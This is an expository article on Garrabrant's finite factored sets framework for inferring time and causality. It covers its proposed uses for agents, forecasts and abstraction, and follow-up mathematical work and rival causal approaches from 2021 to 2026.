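The definition of "before" allows a forecast to come before a decision and the decision to come before its effects, even when the forecast is a coarse version of those effects. For example, a farmer irrigates if the season will be dry and the pump works. One factor determines whether the season is dry, a second determines whether the pump works, and a third determines whether hail damages the crop. The effects are a full record of the weather, the irrigation and the harvest.

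| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Forecast: the season will be dry | season |
| Decision: irrigate or not | season, pump |
| Effects: the full record | season, pump, hail |

The forecast is a function of the full record, but its history is the smallest, so there is no loop.

The example also shows a limit, since a forecast that comes strictly before the decision can't contain anything the pump could change. A farmer weighing the options wants to know the harvest both with and without irrigation. Only one of those harvests will happen, so the pair of predictions is not a coarse version of the actual harvest. A modeller could make the predictions a function of the full record by including the farmer's notebook in the later world, but the same would be true of anything the farmer wrote down, however poor the predictions were.

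Filan's objection that forecasts can be wrong also applies to the farmer. Garrabrant appealed to high-level models in reply, and added that he would draw no arrow in either direction between a merely noisy forecast and the outcome. If he had to use a graph, he would at least draw an undirected line between a forecast and the outcome to represent a logical connection that is not really causal.

Noise weakens the farmer example less than this suggests. Suppose a fourth factor sometimes makes the forecast wrong. The decision relies on the forecast and the full record includes the decision, so the error factor is in the histories of all three, and their order still holds. But an ordinary causal graph can now represent the situation too, because the forecast depends on the season, the decision on the forecast, and the harvest on the decision, with no loop. Factored sets have an advantage here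 only if the forecast is an exact function of the effects.

Exactness is most plausible for computer programs. MIRI's May 2021 essay describes two programs that read each other's code and cooperate because each can prove that the other will. Garrabrant wanted to place an abstract proof of cooperation before the actual runs of the programs. Filan asked what a perfect prediction by Omega would leave out, and Garrabrant said that it doesn't need to leave anything out. The prediction and the choice would be one variable, which influences both how the boxes are filled and which are taken. He thought abstraction was needed when the person can also simulate Omega and so find predictions about themselves. Those predictions have to be incomplete, because a computation can't contain a full record of itself and because the person could read a prediction and do the opposite. Garrabrant gives no factored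 set for such a case, and says only that the framework may provide the tools.

### Frames, teams and summaries

Garrabrant already had a formalism for agents. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts with a set of acts that an agent can freely choose, a set of states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome of each act and state together. In its example, a driver picks the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is always worth 5. The same example is a factored set model with two factors, route and weather. It has six hidden worlds, four of which lead to an outcome worth 5. The model lacks only a label marking which factor is the driver.

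Garrabrant told Filan that he was dissatisfied with Cartesian frames because they assume the product of acts and states, and that trying to explain this product led him to orthogonality. He also thinks that frames mostly fail to capture time. His *Time in Cartesian Frames* represents an agent that persists over time as a sequence of frames. The agent controls less and observes more as the sequence goes on.

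Frames could also describe agents within agents, such as a corporation's sales department. For factored sets, Garrabrant suggested to Filan that C is a subagent of D if D screens off C from W, meaning that C and W are orthogonal given D. A team member fits this definition if their work affects the world only through the team's official output. But the condition is symmetric in C and W, so the world also counts as a subagent of the team. Garrabrant acknowledged that the translation might lose something, but he didn't want to have to decide which partitions count as agents.

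Garrabrant's proposal about abstraction uses the same condition. A simple description Y is a good abstraction of a complicated structure if Y screens off that structure from W. For someone who cares only about the noisy reading Z, the single bit Y can replace X and V without loss. This is why Y is counterfactable relative to Z, since a relatively counterfactable variable is a good summary of its own history. The test is strict because any detail that affects W other than through Y breaks orthogonality, however small its effect. He describes the idea as vague and rough.

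Garrabrant allows more approximation when he suggests that agents might simply assume orthogonality. An agent that sees heads could assume, without checking, that its choice has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails, which is the second condition for observation. This is often harmless, but in the counterfactual mugging an agent that makes the corresponding assumption forgoes $4,950 on average.

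Conditional time compares histories within an event. Suppose three coins are tossed. Let X record the first and third, and let Y record the third and whether the first two match. X is strictly before Y, because Y also depends on the second coin. If we condition on the first two matching, Y's history contains only the third coin, while X's contains all three, because the first two must now agree. Y is now strictly before X. Garrabrant was unsure whether conditional time has any philosophical importance, but he told Filan he had a vague hope that it might help to define agency. A plan to eat later causes a trip to the shop now, so the order inside an agent may differ from the order in physics.

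### Who supplies the factors

Observation, counterfactability and conditional time have exact definitions that anyone with a factored set can check. For loops, abstraction and simplifying assumptions, the post only suggests where such definitions might help. In both cases somebody has to supply the factors. Garrabrant conceded in the discussion under the forum version of the MIRI talk that a large Game of Life computation has "an obnoxious number of factorizations", each with its own definition of "before".

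Choosing X and Y as the factors instead of X and V makes Y counterfactable instead of V. Data like those in the earlier table would favour X and V, but Filan noted that he doesn't get many reruns of his own life. Garrabrant agreed that inference makes most sense for a trial that someone can repeat a great many times. An agent facing an unusual decision will rarely have such data, so it must rely on its judgement of which things could vary separately.

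The definitions don't provide a decision rule either. They identify what an agent can safely assume, but the agent still needs probabilities and a way to weigh outcomes. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. If a person will meet one of the two, refusing is the better policy when the chance of meeting No-mega is above about 33%. Histories do not depend on probabilities, so the person cannot use them to work out whether the chance is that high.

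## Follow-up work, reception and rival approaches, 2021 to 2026

Garrabrant's post on applications drew one comment, which corrected a slip. Readers had asked most of their questions under the introductory talk, posted three months earlier. In April 2026, the list of posts on the subject at LessWrong, the forum where the series appeared, showed 97 comments and 151 points from readers' votes for the talk, and 34 points for the applications post. The highest score on the list was 183 points, for *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated introduction by Magdalena Wache.

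Most of the early writing explained the framework rather than using it. Filan posted two worked examples of conditional orthogonality, and Thomas Kehrenberg explored the definitions with toy examples. Rohin Shah (2021), a researcher at DeepMind, summarised the sequence in his *Alignment Newsletter*. His example was a menu of chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet, which can be factored into type of food and temperature, or into initial letter and number of words. The first factorization is more useful for working out whether an order needs a glass.

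Shah was attracted to the framework because it covers every possible feature of the data, and so might bring together causal inference and neural networks. Neural networks learn which features matter, while existing methods of causal inference need someone to supply them. But he pointed out that nobody had yet combined the two or applied the framework to embedded agents, and that its only applications were a few small examples of causal inference. He also admitted that he could follow each step in the proof of the fundamental theorem but had little intuition for the whole.

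After Wache's introduction appeared, a reader asked in *Using finite factored sets for causal representation* whether an algorithm based on the framework could learn objects from a video or find concepts inside a language model. Matthias Mayer replied that he was still writing up a proof that a computer could do the inference at all.

### Mayer's thesis

Mayer included the proof in his bachelor's thesis, which he posted in 2023 as *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*. Garrabrant starts with a set and factors it, whereas Mayer starts with the factors, takes their product, and treats every variable as a function on that product. The mathematics is the same, but Mayer's version is closer to how most people think about random variables.

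Garrabrant had asked in his post whether a computer could always determine if an ordering follows from a given list of independences and dependences. A search can show that an ordering does not follow by finding a model that fits the list but violates the ordering. If the search finds none, a larger one might still exist. Garrabrant noted that an upper bound on the size of the models worth checking would solve the problem, but he didn't have one. Mayer proved that the question is decidable, meaning that some procedure always finishes with the right answer.

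That procedure could be slow. A set of four worlds has 15 partitions, but a set of ten has 115,975. Each conditional independence involves three partitions, so ten worlds give about 1.6 quadrillion possible triples to test. Garrabrant had listed efficient inference as a separate problem, and Mayer said he would probably work on it next. His posts up to August 2026 include no result on it, so the problem still appears to be open.

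The thesis also extends Garrabrant's two inference examples from bits to groups, which are sets with an operation that can always be undone. Suppose a job starts at hour X on a twelve-hour clock, takes V hours and ends at hour Y. Any two of these determine the third, as with XOR. If X and V are orthogonal, the earlier proof works unchanged and shows that X is strictly before Y.

Mayer also translated Pearl's graphs into the new framework. He proved that d-separation in a graph is equivalent to conditional orthogonality in the corresponding product of factors. He then defined interventions, in which somebody sets a variable from outside, and showed that they give the same probabilities as in the graph.

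### Infinitely many worlds and factors

In the middle part of his post, Garrabrant considers what happens when the sets are infinite, largely because he wanted to handle continuous time. Pearl's inference relies on the relation between a node and its parents, but in continuous time no moment comes immediately before another. Garrabrant's "before" relates ancestors to descendants without reference to parents, so he hoped it would carry over to physics.

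He conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds whenever the number of factors is finite, even if each factor has infinitely many values. He expected it to fail with infinitely many factors, and gave an example that amounts to an infinite row of coins. Let X be whether every coin lands heads, and Y whether every coin lands tails. Each depends on all the coins, so X and Y should not count as orthogonal. But if the coins are independent, "all heads" can have a positive probability only if the chance of heads approaches 1 along the row, and then "all tails" has probability zero. So in every permitted distribution, at least one of the two variables is constant with probability 1, which makes X and Y independent.

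Another difficulty is how to define history for questions that have no smallest sufficient set of factors, such as whether a string of bits contains finitely many ones. Garrabrant considered defining the history as the factors that all the sufficient sets share. For this question they share none, so its history would be empty and the question would be orthogonal to itself, like a constant. Garrabrant thought this might be desirable. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, such a question has a probability of 0 or 1 whenever the bits are independent, so it behaves like a constant probabilistically. He was more optimistic about a definition based on first merging the factors into finitely many groups and then looking for orthogonality among the groups.

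*Countably Factored Spaces* extends the framework to countably infinitely many factors, but proves only the half of the fundamental theorem that says orthogonality implies independence. The converse was hard to prove because Garrabrant's argument relies on polynomials, which lose their convenient properties when the sums and products are infinite. The same post reports that Filan had separately extended all of the original results to countable sets with finitely many factors.

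Mayer's thesis also handles continuous quantities, but without conditioning. A continuous quantity takes any exact value with probability zero, so changing a conditional history at one value doesn't change any probability. In October 2023 Mayer gave an example in which no smallest conditional history exists. Three days later he showed that one exists once the modeller fixes which sets of outcomes are negligible. In November he used this definition in *The fundamental theorem for measurable factor spaces* to prove the theorem for finitely many factors. This result is a version of Garrabrant's conjecture for spaces on which probabilities are well defined.

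A commenter congratulated Mayer on the progress and suggested that he name a concrete problem the theorem solves. Mayer has said that a direct application would need a variable with uncountably many values. More generally, he thinks the world is probably infinite in some respects, and he wants a guarantee that enough data will still bring a finite model close to the truth. The theorem alone does not provide that guarantee.

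Infinitely many factors were difficult for Mayer because different distributions can have different negligible sets, meaning sets with probability zero. If every coin in an endless row lands heads with probability 0.3, the share of heads is certain to settle at 30%, but if the probability is 0.4, it is certain to settle at 40%. Each distribution gives probability zero to what the other makes certain, so the modeller can't choose one collection of negligible sets for both.

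Mayer's *A theory of structural independence*, from December 2024, avoids this problem by fixing one distribution in advance. Mayer considers only distributions that keep the factors independent and give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the fixed one. Under these restrictions, the paper proves the theorem for conditional independence in what Mayer calls a fully general setting. If the fixed distribution makes all the coins fair, "all heads" and "all tails" both have probability zero, so X and Y are effectively constants with empty histories and Garrabrant's counterexample no longer applies. The infinite conditional case therefore now has a solution, but it depends on the choice of distribution, whereas history in a finite factored set does not involve probabilities. Garrabrant's hoped-for applications to continuous time and physics remain undeveloped.

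### Factored space models

In 2021 Garrabrant said that an introduction for people who learn causal structure from data might begin with graphs, but that he would end up throwing them away. In *Factored space models* (2024), Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell gave graphs a larger role. In their motivating example, an image, the given variables are pixels and the causal variables, such as the positions of objects, are functions of the pixels. They want one model that includes both kinds of variable.

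A simpler example in the paper has many quantities, together called X, their mean Y, and a noisy measurement Z of the mean. Two independences hold:

- X and Z are independent given Y, because the measurement depends on the quantities only through their mean.
- Y and Z are independent given X, because anyone who knows all the quantities already knows the mean.

D-separation always obeys the intersection axiom, under which these two independences imply that Z is independent of X and Y together. That conclusion is false here, because the measurement carries information about the mean.

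No graph on these variables can match the independences. Z depends on the others, so an arrow must join it either to Y or to one of the quantities. An arrow between Y and Z contradicts the second independence, as it did for the earlier noisy reading of Y. An arrow between Z and any of the quantities contradicts the first. The difficulty arises because the mean is a function of the quantities, so collecting more data would not help.

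This problem does not arise in a factored space. If the quantities are independent, each can have its own factor, and the noise can have another. Y's history then contains all the quantities, and Z's contains the quantities and the noise, so the two overlap. Y is constant once X is known, so its history is then empty. Once Y is known, the quantities may constrain one another through their mean, but Z varies only with the noise. Both independences therefore hold, and Z still depends on X and Y when neither is known.

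The paper also shows how to turn a graph into a factored space. A graph with one arrow, from A to B, where both are 0 or 1, fits Shah's earlier example of rain and a wet sidewalk. Its space has three two-valued factors: the value of A, the value B takes if A is 0, and the value B takes if A is 1. The table lists the eight elements as three digits each, in that order.

| Observed world | Elements |
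|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 000, 001 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 010, 011 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 100, 110 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 101, 111 |

Each observed world corresponds to two elements, because one of the two factors for B is always unused. A's history contains only the first factor and B's contains all three, so A is strictly before B, as the arrow suggests. If A is known to be 0, B's history shrinks to the second factor alone. A variable with more parents needs more factors, one for every combination of the parents' values.

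Interventions work much as they do in Garrabrant's two-factor version of such a graph. Setting B to 1 means fixing the second and third factors at 1, which does not change A.

The three probabilities can reproduce any distribution over A and B, including the earlier table of X and Y, in which Y differed from X 20% of the time whatever X was. But in this space, whether A and B differ depends on all three factors, so it is not orthogonal to A, and the equal error rates are a numerical coincidence. In Garrabrant's model, which has X and V as factors, the equal rates follow from the factorization. The same data can come from a space that copies the graph or from one that accounts for the extra independence, and his inference of time depends on preferring the second.

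The main theorem of *Factored space models* restates the fundamental theorem for random variables and includes the corresponding theorem about d-separation as a special case. The paper gives no algorithm for finding a factored space from data and analyses no data set. It also leaves out interventions, although Mayer had already defined them in his thesis.

### The case for staying with graphs

Graphs can accommodate some deterministic variables. In 1990 Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl proposed a stronger rule called D-separation, with a capital D. The user marks the nodes that are functions of their parents, and a marked node also counts as known whenever the known variables determine its value. This is enough for the mean example, using a graph with arrows from the quantities to Y and from Y to Z, and with Y marked as a function of the quantities. Knowing X then makes Y known, and knowing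 Y blocks the path from X to Z.

The rule can still miss independences that depend on which function is involved. Let Y be X XOR V again, and let T be a noisy reading of V. X and Y together determine V, so V and T are independent given X and Y. But D-separation only infers that a variable is known from its causes, not from its effects, so it doesn't count V as known and treats V and T as dependent because of the arrow from V to T. A factored space captures the independence because V is constant given X and Y, which makes its history given X and Y empty.

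Garrabrant complained to Filan that inferring a graph from data is harder than reading independences off it. Mayer's 2024 theory reproduces some of Garrabrant's method in Pearl's framework. Mayer restates the two-bit example using structural causal models, the systems of equations behind causal graphs. In any such model where the independence of X and V is not a numerical coincidence, X is an ancestor of Y, so Garrabrant's inference can be made without giving up graphs.

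Other researchers use a separate causal model for each level of description. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach as a foundation for explaining neural networks. (This is Atticus Geiger, not the Geiger of D-separation.) In the simplest version, the investigator matches each variable in the simple model with a group of variables in the detailed one, and specifies how the group's values translate. The simple model is a good abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

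In the mean example, the detailed model contains all the quantities, while the simple model contains only Z and the mean, Y. Setting the quantities to 2, 4 and 6 must have the same effect on Z as setting Y to 4. The intersection axiom is not a problem here because no single graph contains both the quantities and their mean.

Causal abstraction suits neural networks, because researchers can set a network's internal values and see what changes. Others have used neural networks to learn abstractions of this general kind, with experiments on image data. The factored-space paper uses images as motivation but includes no such experiment. Causal abstraction is therefore the more practical choice for analysing a particular network today. It helps less with Garrabrant's original problem, which requires the rough and detailed versions of the consequences to share a single order, because it uses two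 separate models, each with its own order.

Other methods find deterministic causes in data without factored sets. Baumgartner (2009), in *Uncovering deterministic causal structures*, gives a procedure for on/off variables. It finds the deterministic dependencies in the data, removes redundant conditions from them, and then assigns a causal structure, or several if the data are ambiguous. Unlike Garrabrant's approach, this is an actual procedure, but the XOR example shows another difference. If each of X, V and Y is the XOR of the other two, the possible combinations of values are the same whichever variable was derived from the others. Only the frequencies of those combinations can distinguish the derived variable, and Garrabrant's method relies on them.

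### Uptake since 2024

Few people have taken up the framework. Mayer and Wache, who did the most to develop and explain it after 2021, both became Garrabrant's co-authors. In April 2026 the IT University of Copenhagen still listed Garrabrant and colleagues' paper as a preprint, and LessWrong's list contained only one post written after 2023. The follow-up work has been mostly mathematical and has dealt mainly with the questions Garrabrant posed as theorems to prove. The proposals about agents have received much less attention since his own 2022 work on counterfactuals.
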